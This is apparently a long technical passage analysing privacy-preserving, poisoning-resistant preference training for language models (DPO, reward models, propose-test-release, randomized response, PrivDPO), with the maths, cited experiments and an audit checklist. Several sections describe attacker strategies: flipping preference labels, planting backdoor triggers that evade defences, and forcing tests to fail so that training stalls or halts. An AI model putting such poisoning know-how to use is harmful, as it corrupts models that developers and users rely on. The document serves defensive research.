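*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must reverse to succeed against DPO with a log-linear policy. As in the label-privacy calculation, reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β if feature vectors have length at most 1.

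An attacker who wants training to end at a particular policy must cancel the gradient that the honest labels produce there. If that gradient has length G, the attacker must reverse at least G/(2β) labels. At β = 0.1, the fifteen annotators' 1,500 labels can cancel a total gradient of at most 300, or about 0.01 per comparison in the dataset. Reversing G/(2β) labels may not be enough, because the gradient shifts available to the attacker may not add up to the right direction.

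### Poison that passes the test

Wang and colleagues tested the trimmed sum against several kinds of corruption. In one experiment, they systematically swapped 20% of the labels in EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. At ε = 2, accuracy fell from 76.4% with clean labels to 73.9%. But none of their attacks took the privacy test into account, and an attacker who knows about the test has better options.

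One way poisoned labels can still influence training is through short gradients. After a correct pass, every gradient left in the sum has length at most τ, so K hostile ones can shift the sum by at most Kτ. With 13 hostile labels in a batch of 256 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 6.5, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.55. Over 1,176 steps, a constant pull of 6.5 adds up to about 7,600, but the noise changes direction at random and typically adds up to only about 19, so only honest labels can counteract the pull.

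The trainer can drop a hostile gradient even when its length is below τ, because it drops the F longest gradients whatever their length. When a batch passes, at least 18 of the dropped gradients are usually below τ.

The product campaign in the running example does not require such care. Suppose honest annotators split evenly between an answer that recommends the competitor's product and one that recommends a rival. Fifteen hostile annotators raise the first answer's share of the labels to 52.5%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.10 between the two answers instead of 0.

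Training the language model amplifies this small reward gap. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the product answer over its rival by 2.7. A model that would otherwise have given each answer half the time now recommends the product 73% of the time.

Trimming gradients by norm does not help here and could make matters worse. At a gap of 0.10, a rescaled gradient has length 0.475 if the label favours the product and 0.525 if it favours the rival. The longer gradients all come from honest annotators, and the trainer drops the longest first.

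Planted triggers need not look like outliers either. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests with unseen triggers. Spectral Signatures, a filter that removes examples whose internal representations stand out, lowered this to 72.5%. The most effective defence, merging the poisoned model with another, lowered it to 53.2%.

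Nobody seems to have tested trimming by norm against such triggers, but the gradient lengths suggest when it would miss them. Before the first update, a planted comparison's rescaled gradient is the same length as any other. Once the model has learned the trigger, it predicts the planted label, so the gradient is short. Trimming can remove planted comparisons only between these two points, and only if the model learns to refuse violent requests before it learns the trigger's exception.

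### Making the test fail

Each long gradient lowers the safety margin by one, so attackers can also try to make the test fail. If it fails, the trainer goes back to using the full sum, which is clipped but not trimmed. The limit on how far the attackers can shift the sum then rises from Kτ to KR, which doubles it when τ/R = 0.5.

A batch with 42 long gradients passes 99.3% of the time at F = 64. But random sampling makes the number of long gradients vary from batch to batch, and the test usually fails when there are 47 or more. The table averages over that variation. As before, the model has correctly learned a gap of 2 on every comparison, and hostile annotators always choose the worse answer.

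| Hostile share of labels | Average number of long gradients | Steps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 42 | 75% |
| 10% | 53 | 18% |

The fifteen annotators therefore make about one test in four fail just by voting for worse answers. If the hostile share were 10%, the test would pass too rarely to justify the privacy budget it uses. Repeated failures also raise F to its maximum, so later steps lose more honest dissent.

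Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, is easier to stop. Scattered outliers halt training once they exceed 10.6% of a batch. If the outliers form a tight cluster, they also count as close to one another, so the score for a share x of outliers is the batch size times [(1 − x)² + x²], and the limit rises to 11.3%. In a batch of 50, six outliers are enough to halt training in either case.

Attackers can halt a run with fewer than 11% of all annotators, because a single bad batch ends it. If 5% of annotators are hostile, a random batch of 50 has a 3.8% chance of containing six or more of them. Over 180 steps, this would halt 99.9% of runs. If 3% were hostile, about half of runs would halt, and if 2% were, about one in twelve would. These figures exclude the effect of noise in the test, which would halt many runs even without attackers.

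For the trimmed sum, a safer fallback is to keep trimming after a failed test but add the full noise, σR. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the robust statistic can also serve as the fallback. Adding or removing one comparison changes the trimmed sum by at most R, so the privacy accounting stays the same. In a batch with 50 long gradients and F = 64, the trainer would still drop all 50. Long gradients could remain in the sum only if there were more than F of them. But the trainer would also lose honest dissent on the steps where Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve it.

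Another option is to skip the update when the test fails. That keeps hostile gradients out, but it lets attackers stall the training. At a pass rate of 18%, only about 210 of the 1,176 steps would change the model, although every test would use some of the privacy budget. A fixed rule that drops every gradient longer than τ avoids this problem because it has no test that attackers can make fail.

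AUP-RLHF needs a fallback so that training can continue after a halt. The developer could set aside part of the privacy budget in advance and use it to continue from the current model with ordinary clipped averages for each annotator. Attackers could then force the switch to the fallback, but they could not end the run.

Of these, the trimmed sum with full noise seems the best default for the running example, because attackers who make the test fail then achieve nothing beyond adding noise. It is a worse choice when honest annotators disagree strongly.

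### Honest minorities look like attackers

Sincere dissent produces long gradients just as planted labels do, and averaging over a person's labels does not always distinguish the two. Suppose each annotator gives 100 labels and the model has learned a gap of 2 on every comparison. Under the earlier assumptions about rescaled gradients, the average gradient has length 0.088 for an attacker who always chooses the worse answer and 0.083 for someone who sincerely holds the opposite view on every comparison. No choice of τ will reliably separate these two annotators.

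Annotators who disagree with the majority on only some subjects are less likely to be excluded. With τ = 0.06, annotators count as long only if they hold the opposite view on more than about 44% of their comparisons, so someone who disagrees about religion but not about cooking or code would normally stay in. Comparisons on the same subject probably have similar gradients, which would lower the 44% cutoff.

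The original fallback, which uses the full sum when the test fails, protects larger minorities but not small ones. Consider a batch of 110 annotators with F = 27 and a minority whose averages all exceed τ. If the minority makes up 5% of the batch, the margin is 21 or 22, the test passes at least 98% of the time, and the trainer drops every member of the minority without any sign of trouble. If it makes up 15%, the margin is 10 or 11, the test almost always fails, and the full sum includes the whole minority. Continuing to trim after a failed test would remove most or all of the larger minority too.

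AUP-RLHF also treats sincere minorities and attackers alike. If a sincere 5% of annotators have average gradients far from everyone else's, they halt the run just as attackers would. In batches that pass the test, the method removes them as outliers.

Wang and colleagues' results on clean data give some idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when trimming removes unusual but correct examples. On EMNIST, their method was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary private training at ε = 2, and 2.0 points less accurate at ε = 2.5. The loss may be larger on rare or difficult characters than these averages show, and reward-model accuracy could similarly fail to reflect harm to minorities.

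### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that training with the trimmed sum ends near the best parameters w\* even if attackers choose some of the gradients. They make these assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant μ, and its gradient changes smoothly, with constant s.
- No honest gradient is longer than R.
- Honest gradients are correct on average, with variance at most v.
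- Attackers control at most F of the B gradients at each step, and F is less than B/2.

If the learning rate γ is small enough, the expected squared distance from w\* is eventually at most M/(1 − ρ), where

ρ = 1 − 2γμ(B − 2F) + γ²·[B² + (B − F + 1)(B − F)s²],

M = γ²(B − F + 1)·[(B − F)v + d(στ)²] + (F/B)²R²,

and d is the number of parameters. The last term of M is the effect of corruption, and it does not shrink with the learning rate.

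This bound is weaker than it looks. Strong convexity makes the gradient at least μ times the distance from w\*, and the second assumption caps the gradient at R, so both assumptions can hold only if the parameters stay within R/μ of w\*. Even with the best learning rate, the theorem's bound on this distance is at least F/(B − 2F) times R/μ. If F is a quarter of the batch, the theorem at best halves the limit that the assumptions already imply, and if F is a third or more, it does not improve on that limit.

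The proof also assumes that the honest gradients left after trimming are correct on average, but they are not a random sample because the trainer has removed the longest ones. On preference data, this selection makes the model overconfident even when nobody is attacking.

Wang and colleagues write that no gradients are corrupted when the test fails, which is false if attackers made it fail. Their calculation for this case doesn't need the claim, because it still subtracts the largest effect that F gradients of length R could have, and clipping keeps gradients within that length. Once FR is corrected to FR² in one term, the argument works with up to F hostile gradients in the full sum.

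After the repair, the corruption term is the same whether the test passes or fails, and the full sum converges at least as fast as the trimmed one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that trimming resists poison better than clipping alone. A proof that used τ would give a tighter bound, since no gradient left after a correct pass is longer than τ. At τ/R = 0.5, the corruption term would be a quarter as large on those steps, but attackers could restore the larger term by making the test fail.

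The theorem also requires the noise after a pass to be at least 87% of the noise after a failure when F is a quarter of the batch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments the ratio was between 50% and 67%, so the theorem as stated covers none of them. The condition only ensures that the fallback's error is smaller than the error after a pass. Without it, a similar bound holds with the fallback's larger noise in M.

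### Does privacy make training robust?

Differential privacy also limits attackers. Under pure privacy (δ = 0), k poisoners can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), by the group privacy rule. At ε = 1, five poisoners can make an outcome at most 148 times as likely. If honest training would produce a particular backdoor once in 100,000 runs, they could raise that to at most 0.15% of runs. For fifteen poisoners the factor is 3.3 million, which is too large to give much protection. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, who found that differential privacy alone does not stop attackers who poison a large share of the examples.

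Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, show when this kind of protection is enough. If a pure ε-differentially private procedure gives an inaccurate answer on honest data with probability p, then after attackers replace k people's data, that probability is at most e^(kε)·p. The procedure is therefore robust when p is small enough to keep this bound small, even if its designer never considered attackers.

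To keep failures below 1% against fifteen poisoners at ε = 1, p must be at most three in a billion. No developer could confirm a probability that small by repeating the training, and there is no proof of it for a neural reward model.

The developer's actual privacy loss is also far higher. In the run with 301 annotators, ε was 20 per annotator, so the exponent for fifteen of them would be 300. Recruiting more annotators does not solve this if the hostile share stays the same. With 3,603 annotators, ε falls to 5.7, but 5% of them is 180 people, and the exponent for that group exceeds 1,000.

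Propose-test-release also has a δ above zero, which is a problem because Georgiev and Hopkins require either pure privacy or an exponentially small δ, roughly e^(−kε) for k poisoners. The test's failure probability δ0 would have to be that small too, which would raise the pass threshold b·ln(1/(2δ0)) to about b·k·ε. Since ε is at least 1/b, this is about k or more. With b = 1 and a total ε of 2, protection against fifteen poisoners would require a margin of about 30. The test would pass only on data that fifteen changes could not make unstable, so the statistic would already need most of that robustness.

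The theorem also does not cover many practical private algorithms. Georgiev and Hopkins compare five algorithms for estimating a mean with few nonzero entries. The theorem covers three, but two take exponential time and the third requires solving large optimization problems. It does not cover the two fast algorithms, because making their failures rare enough would take too much extra data.

### Does robustness make training private?

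*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn any robust estimator into a private one. For each possible answer θ, the method counts how many people's data would have to change for the robust estimator to give an answer close to θ. It then picks θ at random with probability proportional to exp(−ε·count). Changing one person's data changes each count by at most one, so the method satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter 2ε.

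The counts resemble the safety margin in propose-test-release, but they are used to choose an answer directly, without first guessing a bound to propose. If the estimator is robust, answers far from the truth have high counts and very low probability.

How much data does this take? Let a(η) be the robust estimator's error when attackers control a fraction η of the data, and let D be the number of parameters. To achieve an error of 2·a(η₀) with failure probability of about p, the number of people must be at least

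[D·ln(2a(η)/a(η₀)) + ln(1/p) + O(ln(ηn))]/(ηε), for every η from η₀ to 1.

If we ignore the last term in the brackets and set η₀ = 5%, ε = 1 and p = 1%, the condition at η = η₀ alone requires about 230 people for ten parameters and 14,000 for a thousand. So 301 annotators might be nearly enough for a linear reward model with ten features, at a total ε of 2 for everything each person contributed. The method would be worth trying there, since a private median of the same weights was too noisy to be useful.

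The procedure is impractical for estimating a language model's parameters because the number of annotators would have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and the procedure has no fast implementation in general. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some important cases, such as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Their pure-privacy result also requires the parameters to lie in a bounded region.

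Allowing δ above zero removes the need for bounds but requires a stronger kind of robustness. On every possible dataset, the estimator must either reject the data or give an answer that a limited number of changes to the data cannot move far. Nobody seems to have shown this for a complete run of reward-model training. Even if a trimmed sum is stable at each step, small differences can grow over a thousand updates to a neural network.

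Even where the conversion works, it can require more data than necessary. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of estimating every coordinate of a mean to within a fixed error, where a closer analysis shows that the same mechanism needs fewer samples than their general result suggests.

### When noise hides the attackers

Privacy and robustness conflict most sharply under local trust. Suppose each annotator's device clips a gradient with 10,000 coordinates to length 1 and adds noise of standard deviation 1.1 to each coordinate. The noise has a length of about 110. A gradient of length 1 raises the expected squared length from 12,100 to 12,101, but the squared length has a standard deviation of 171. A trainer who dropped the longest vectors would therefore be dropping vectors almost at random. Adding coordinates makes hostile gradients even harder to detect by length, because the noise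 gets longer while clipping still limits each gradient to length 1.

Wang and colleagues consider a 2021 study by Guerraoui and colleagues close to this setting. The study combined privacy with resistance to hostile machines in distributed training with an untrusted server.

Under central trust, the trainer can trim the exact gradients before adding noise to their sum, so that noise does not interfere with the trimming. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the test also needs noise. Without privacy, a trainer who expected 42 long gradients in a batch could set F at 42. To pass the noisy test 99.3% of the time, the trainer has to set F at 64, and so also discards 22 short gradients at every step.

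When the privacy unit is an annotator, the trainer discards more honest data. In a batch of 110 with F = 27 and five or six hostile annotators, it drops about 21 honest annotators' averages, nearly a fifth of the batch. Larger batches shrink the fraction lost, since the number of extra gradients dropped stays about the same. Twenty-two gradients are 9% of a batch of 256 and 2% of a batch of 1,024.

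## Comparing the method with simpler ones

The test accounts for about 60% of the privacy loss in each training step. Without it, a developer could add less noise for the same total privacy loss, so the test is worth including only if it improves the model more than that reduction in noise would.

### The image experiments

The only direct evidence comes from image classification. Wang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They corrupted 10% or 20% of the examples by changing labels at random or by adding heavy noise to the images or the gradients. On EMNIST they also swapped labels systematically and reversed the sign of gradients. They also fine-tuned only the last layer of two larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, using CIFAR-10.

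The main baseline always drops the longest quarter of the gradients and adds noise scaled to the clipping bound R, with no test. Propose-test-release was more accurate in all 78 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 11.5 percentage points. Each figure is an average of five runs, but the tables include no measure of spread, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

They also compared the method with plain DP-SGD, which doesn't trim, though only on EMNIST. These are the accuracies at ε = 2.5:

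| Corruption | Plain DP-SGD | Trimmed sum, no test | Propose-test-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| 10% of labels | 79.3% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| 20% of labels | 77.4% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| 10% of images | 81.0% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| 20% of images | 79.4% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| 10% of gradients | 76.6% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| 20% of gradients | 75.7% | 76.7% | 77.2% |

With the results at ε = 2 included, propose-test-release beat plain DP-SGD in 11 of 14 comparisons. It lost on clean data at both values of ε, and once when 10% of the images were noisy. Plain DP-SGD beat the trimmed sum without a test in 10 of the 14. The baseline in the 78 comparisons was therefore weak, and a trainer should give more weight to the 14 comparisons with DP-SGD.

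At ε = 2.5, propose-test-release was 2.0 points behind DP-SGD on clean labels and 1.3 points ahead when 10% were wrong. Linear interpolation between those two results suggests that the methods perform equally when about 6% of labels are wrong. At ε = 2, the figure is about 5%. If preference data behaved the same way, the two methods would perform about equally with the fifteen hostile annotators, who supply 5% of the labels.

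### Where the gain comes from

Part of the gain over the trimmed baseline should come from lower noise. On MNIST and EMNIST, the noise was 0.55 when the test passed and 1.1 when it failed, compared with 0.7 for the baseline. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 2.7, so the test lowered the average noise variance if it passed on at least 60% of steps. For the pretrained networks, 52% was enough. The published tables don't include pass rates, so outside readers can't tell how often the noise was lower.

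The methods also differed in how much they trimmed. The baseline dropped a quarter of every batch, while propose-test-release adjusted its trim level and went back to the full sum after a failed test. On MNIST, that difference may have mattered more than the noise. At ε = 3, propose-test-release's gain over the baseline fell from 3.9 points on clean data, where fixed trimming removes the most honest examples, to 3.1 with 10% of labels wrong and 1.4 with 20% wrong.

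The largest gain, 11.5 points, has a similar explanation. It occurred on clean MNIST at ε = 5, where the baseline scored 81.3%, down from 87.5% at ε = 3. A larger privacy budget should help, but here it meant more training steps without the trimmed examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network forgot what it had learned from those examples.

The pretrained networks showed the opposite pattern. At ε = 3, the gain for ResNet18 rose from 4.2 points on clean data to 10.3 with 20% of labels wrong, and for VGG11 from 2.0 to 8.6. These runs are the closest to reward-model training, which also starts from a pretrained network. But accuracy was below 53% in all of them, so they may be weak evidence about a model that works well.

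The noisy-gradient experiments are a weak test of robustness because clipping already makes the corruption mostly harmless. Clipping shortens each corrupted gradient to length R, and the gradients point in random directions, so with R = 1, the 51 corrupted gradients in a batch of 256 typically add up to a vector of length about 7. By comparison, privacy noise of 0.7 per coordinate has a length of 70 in a model with only 10,000 parameters. All 51 corrupted gradients also count as long, so the method's test would almost always fail at F = 64, the baseline's trim level.

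Reversed gradients are more informative because reversal doesn't change their length, so trimming by norm can't single them out directly. With 20% of gradients reversed at ε = 2, propose-test-release reached 75.7% and the trimmed baseline reached 65.1%. Wang and colleagues did not report results for plain DP-SGD under this attack, so it is unclear whether the gap arose because the test improved performance or because fixed trimming reduced it.

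### No trial on preference data

Nobody seems to have trained a reward model, or run DPO, with the trimmed sum and its test. The closest experiment is AUP-RLHF's, which uses a different test and appears to have used simulated annotators.

The image results may not carry over, because image labels are far more reliable than preference labels. Even in the worst EMNIST runs, at least 80% of labels were correct. In a preference dataset with a typical score gap of 1, only 73% of honest labels favour the better answer, so an entirely honest dataset would look more corrupted than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

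A useful trial would train the same reward model at the same total ε in four ways:

- plain DP-SGD
- a fixed rule that drops every gradient longer than τ
- a trimmed sum with ordinary noise
- the trimmed sum with its test

The second is the easiest alternative to run, and it is missing from the image experiments. The trial should also report the pass rate and use the same privacy accountant to set each method's noise. By the earlier calculation, a run without the test could use σ = 0.84 for the same privacy loss per step at the developer's sampling rate, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.7. That baseline would have had noisier steps but could have taken more of them, and it is hard to guess which effect would have been larger.

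### Randomizing the labels

If only the labels are private, the trainer can use randomized response instead of adding noise to the gradients. Randomized response flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and the trainer corrects the loss for the flips.

Zhou and colleagues analyse this method in their unified study of RLHF and DPO. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let z be the model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. The ordinary logistic loss is then

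ln(1 + e^z) − y·z.

The label appears only once, multiplied by z, so the trainer can replace it with anything that equals y on average. If ỹ is the label after randomizing, the corrected loss is

ln(1 + e^z) − c(ε)·(ỹ − 1/(1 + e^ε))·z, with c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, c(ε) is 2.16. A received 1 counts as 1.58 and a received 0 as −0.58. An honest 1 arrives unchanged 73% of the time, so its average is 0.73 × 1.58 − 0.27 × 0.58 = 1, which matches the original value.

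For a reward that is linear in d known features, the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times

(1/γ)·[√η + c(ε)·√(d/N)],

if the corruption happens before the randomizing. Here N is the number of labels, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The second term is what it would be with N/c(ε)² unrandomized labels, so at ε = 1 the developer's 30,100 labels are worth about 6,400. If the corruption happens afterwards, √η is also multiplied by c(ε), for the same reason that a vote sent directly to the trainer counted as 2.16 votes. When the comparisons cover every direction in feature space well, η replaces √η in both cases.

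The factor 1/γ makes these bounds loose. It equals 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, so it is about 5 at B = 1 and 150 at B = 5.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT2-large. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 comparisons about personal finance, each with a cautious answer marked preferred and a risky one marked rejected. Another language model judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

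| Setting | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, no corruption | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| ε = 0.5, no corruption | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| ε = 1, 10% corrupted before randomizing | – | 69.6% |
| ε = 1, 10% corrupted after | – | 65.4% |
| ε = 0.5, 10% corrupted before | – | 64.4% |
| ε = 0.5, 10% corrupted after | – | 58.6% |

The order of corruption affected the results in the direction the theory predicts. The gap at ε = 0.5 looks real, since the standard deviations over five runs were below 3 points. At ε = 1, the standard deviations were about 5 points, which is larger than the gap.

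Other features of the experiment make the win rates harder to interpret. At ε = 0.1, randomized response flips 47.5% of the labels, yet the trained models still beat the starting model. Adding random flips and using the corrected loss also improved results when no privacy was required, perhaps because it discourages overconfidence, so some of the advantage may not come from recovering the true labels. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-large on the preferred answers. This step uses the raw labels, so the stated ε does not cover the finished models.

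The method is easy to try because the open-source TRL library includes the corrected loss. The trainer selects the library's "robust" DPO option and enters the flip rate. The correction also handles careless annotators if the trainer knows how often they choose the wrong answer.

### A safer loss for large networks

The corrected loss has a flaw that doesn't appear in the linear theory, because the theory limits the size of the weights. For a received label of 1 at ε = 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^z) − 1.58z, which falls without limit as z grows. A large network that can memorize individual comparisons can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more and more confident in the labels, including flipped ones.

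Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, analyse a loss without this problem. Instead of correcting the label, the trainer calculates how likely the received label was, given that it might have been flipped. If the model gives the received label probability p, the loss at ε = 1 is

−ln(0.46p + 0.27).

This value always lies between 0.31 and 1.31. Weng and colleagues proved that this approach nearly reaches the best possible error rate, which earlier work had suggested it could not reach.

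The loss also has some of the effect of trimming. The table shows how strongly a received label influences the score gap at ε = 1 when the label contradicts the model.

| Gap the model has learned | Corrected loss | Weng and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.03 |

Under the second loss, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect, and no test or trim level is needed. Like trimming, this loss risks discounting honest dissent, though it reduces a label's weight gradually. Weng and colleagues prove their guarantees against corruption for a squared loss, not this one, and leave experiments to future work.

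### Square χPO

The squared loss comes from *Square χPO*, in which Zhou and colleagues modify χPO, a variant of DPO. DPO measures how far the model has moved from the reference model by the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. χPO adds the ratio itself to this logarithm, which further discourages the model from favoring answers that the reference model rarely gives. As a result, χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy under consideration as with DPO.

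Let h be this quantity for the first answer minus the same quantity for the second, and write the received label as ȳ = 1 or −1. Square χPO minimises the sum of

[2σ(βh) − 1 − c(ε)·ȳ]²,

with βh clipped to a fixed range. Without privacy, c(ε) is 1 and no comparison can cost more than 4, whereas the logarithmic loss for a single planted label has no upper limit.

The first analysis bounded the effect of Huber contamination by √η when the contamination came before randomizing and by √(c(ε)·η) when it came after. Weng and colleagues improved these bounds to η and c(ε)·η without changing the algorithm. At ε = 1 and η = 5%, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.05 for contamination before randomizing and from 0.33 to 0.11 for contamination after. They also extended the results to online training, where the model generates new answers and users label them as it learns.

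Even the improved bounds are weak for realistic rewards. Both are multiplied by a factor of at least e^(2r), where r is the largest possible reward. At r = 2 this factor is about 55, so the corruption term is about 2.7. That exceeds the whole range of rewards, and more data would not reduce it.

For central trust, Zhou and colleagues give a second version that protects the whole comparison, including its text. It adds up the squared losses of each candidate policy and picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε·total/8). Replacing one comparison changes the total by at most 4, so the choice is ε-private with δ = 0. In this version the costs of privacy and corruption only add:

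(1 + 1/√ε)·√(ln K/N) + √η,

where K is the number of candidate policies, again ignoring the factor above. Nobody knows how to draw from this distribution efficiently when the candidates are all the settings of a neural network. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

Their experiment used the same finance data and model size, at ε = 0.5 with 10% of labels corrupted. Square χPO won 67.0% of comparisons when corruption came first, compared with 64.2% for χPO. When corruption came last, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%. The corrected DPO loss had scored 64.4% and 58.6% in the same two settings, so the three methods differed only slightly.

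### PrivDPO and private reward models

PrivDPO, the single-label method of Jiang and colleagues, has the strongest evidence on modern language models. They trained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model ranked almost as many test comparisons correctly at ε = 1 as without privacy.

Jiang and colleagues criticise randomized response because the flipped labels bias DPO, which happens with the ordinary loss but not with the corrected loss. PrivDPO's random weights, ψ + 0.6 or ψ − 1.6 at ε = 1, are the same as those the corrected loss produces. The two methods should therefore perform equally well on a single pass through the data, and PrivDPO's results are indirect evidence for randomized response too.

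When training makes several passes, a trainer who flips the labels once can reuse them without further privacy loss. If the trainer instead draws fresh randomness on each pass, the privacy losses add up. With ε = 1 split over three passes, each label's weight, averaged over the passes, has more than three times the variance it would have with a single flip at ε = 1.

PrivDPO is also much easier to run on a large model than the trimmed sum because it only rescales the loss, while trimming needs at least the norm of every comparison's gradient. Jiang and colleagues note that in a model with over 30 billion parameters, one comparison's gradient takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory, and large-scale training software never assembles it in one place. Computing the norms is practical for a small reward model or when training only the last layer.

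PrivDPO does not defend against poisoning. Its randomness averages out, so a planted label has the same expected effect as it would in ordinary DPO.

When the text is private too, the natural alternative is Cho and Sun's private reward modelling, which has the same privacy unit as the trimmed sum but no test. It is the most important baseline for propose-test-release to beat, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

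### Better ways to publish a median

Other methods also compete with propose-test-release in its original use. For the earlier example of 101 ratings spread evenly between 40 and 60, with one rating as the privacy unit, a total ε of 2 and τ = 3, propose-test-release published a median within 9 points of the true one 95% of the time. Changing how ε is divided between the test and the release would not improve this, because the even split is already the best.

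Smooth sensitivity, from Nissim and colleagues, does three times better. It uses the same quantity A(r), the largest local sensitivity within r replacements, but discounts distant datasets instead of rejecting nearby ones:

S = max e^(−βr)·A(r), over r = 0, 1, 2, …

Replacing one annotator changes S by a factor of at most e^β, so scaling the noise to S reveals little about the data. With Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε, privacy requires β = ε/(2·ln(2/δ)), which is 0.082 at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The discounted value of A(r) is largest at r = 11, where the discount reduces A(r) from 2.4 to 0.97. S and the noise scale are therefore both 0.97, and the trainer does not have to guess τ.

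The inverse-sensitivity mechanism is better still. It applies the conversion of Hopkins and colleagues to the median. For each possible answer, it counts the ratings that would have to change to make that answer the median, then draws an answer with probability proportional to exp(−count). Every 0.2 points away from 50 requires one more change, so the probability falls quickly. The table also includes the contested answer, which has 51 ratings near 10 and 50 near 90.

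| Method | Error on clustered ratings, 95% of the time | Result on split ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Propose-test-release | Up to 9 points | Refuses |
| Smooth sensitivity | Up to 3 points | Adds noise of scale 70 |
| Inverse sensitivity | Up to 0.6 points, with δ = 0 | Almost always picks a number from the empty gap |

The inverse-sensitivity median is more accurate here than a private mean, whose error would be up to 1.5 points. For a single published median, the only clear advantage of propose-test-release is that it refuses to publish a number for the split ratings. The other methods publish a meaningless one, with no warning in the output.

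For gradients, the ranking of the methods changes. Sampling in proportion to exp(−count) is impractical in a space with a million coordinates. Smooth sensitivity is a problem because a noise vector with a million coordinates reveals its standard deviation to within about 0.07%. To hide the scale, S would have to change by less than that between neighbouring batches. With F = 64, S would then be at least 95% of the clipping bound, which would barely reduce the noise. Propose-test-release avoids this problem because its noise has only two possible sizes, and the test already protects the choice between them.

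*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics in High Dimensions* (2021), by Liu, Kong and Oh, presents a method that first tests whether the dataset is safe, then draws an answer at random, favouring answers that look central in every direction. The method needs close to the least data possible for problems such as estimating a mean or fitting a regression. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it could suit a reward model with a few features but not a neural network.

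### Which method to try first

If the text is public and annotators give about one label each, the developer should start with randomized labels or PrivDPO. If whole comparisons are private, it is better to start with a reward model trained with plain DP-SGD. The trimmed sum is worth adding only if the developer expects more than about 5% of labels to be corrupted and a rehearsal on public data shows that the test usually passes.

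The table does not rank the methods by ε, because their privacy units differ.

| Method | Privacy unit | Who sees raw labels | Corruption handled | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed sum with a test | One comparison | Trainer | Long gradients, up to the trim level | None |
| Plain DP-SGD | One comparison | Trainer | Only what clipping limits | A 3-billion-parameter model, little better than chance |
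| Randomized response, corrected loss | One label | Nobody but the annotator | Random flips at a known rate | GPT2-large, 1,697 synthetic comparisons |
| Square χPO, local version | One label | Nobody but the annotator | Huber contamination, with a loose bound | GPT2-large, the same comparisons |
| Square χPO, central version | One comparison | Trainer | Huber contamination, with a loose bound | None, and no efficient algorithm |
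| PrivDPO | One label | Trainer | None | Models of 3 to 32 billion parameters |
| AUP-RLHF | All of one annotator's labels | Trainer | A few outlying annotators | Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, apparently with simulated annotators |
| Private median of reward estimates | All of one annotator's labels | Trainer | A hostile minority | None |

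## Checking a finished run

A claim of ε = 2.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is hard to judge without the settings used to produce it. An annotator or regulator who has to rely on such a claim should first ask for a record of the run. The table shows what to ask for, with the developer's run on 30,100 comparisons as an example.

| Item | The developer's run | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One comparison | Does it match what the developer promised? |
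| Neighbouring datasets | Add or remove one comparison | Does the accountant use the same relation? |
| Cap on labels per annotator | 100 | Without a cap, no claim about whole people holds |
| Sampling | Each comparison independently, 0.85% per step | Does the code really do this? |
| Clipping bound R and proposed bound τ | 1 and 0.5 | Which data did the developer use to choose them? |
| Trim level F | 64 | Does it change during training, and how far can it go? |
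| Test settings b and δ0 | 1 and 10⁻⁸ | Do they give the stated pass threshold, 17.7? |
| Noise | 0.55 after a pass, 1.1 after a failure | Does it match τ and R? |
| Steps | 1,176 | Does the count include failed tests? |
| Accountant | Rényi, with wrong passes counted in δ | Does it cover the test as well as the release? |
| Total | ε = 2.67, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Can someone else reproduce it? |
| Share of steps that passed | One figure per 100 steps | Is it high enough to justify the test? |

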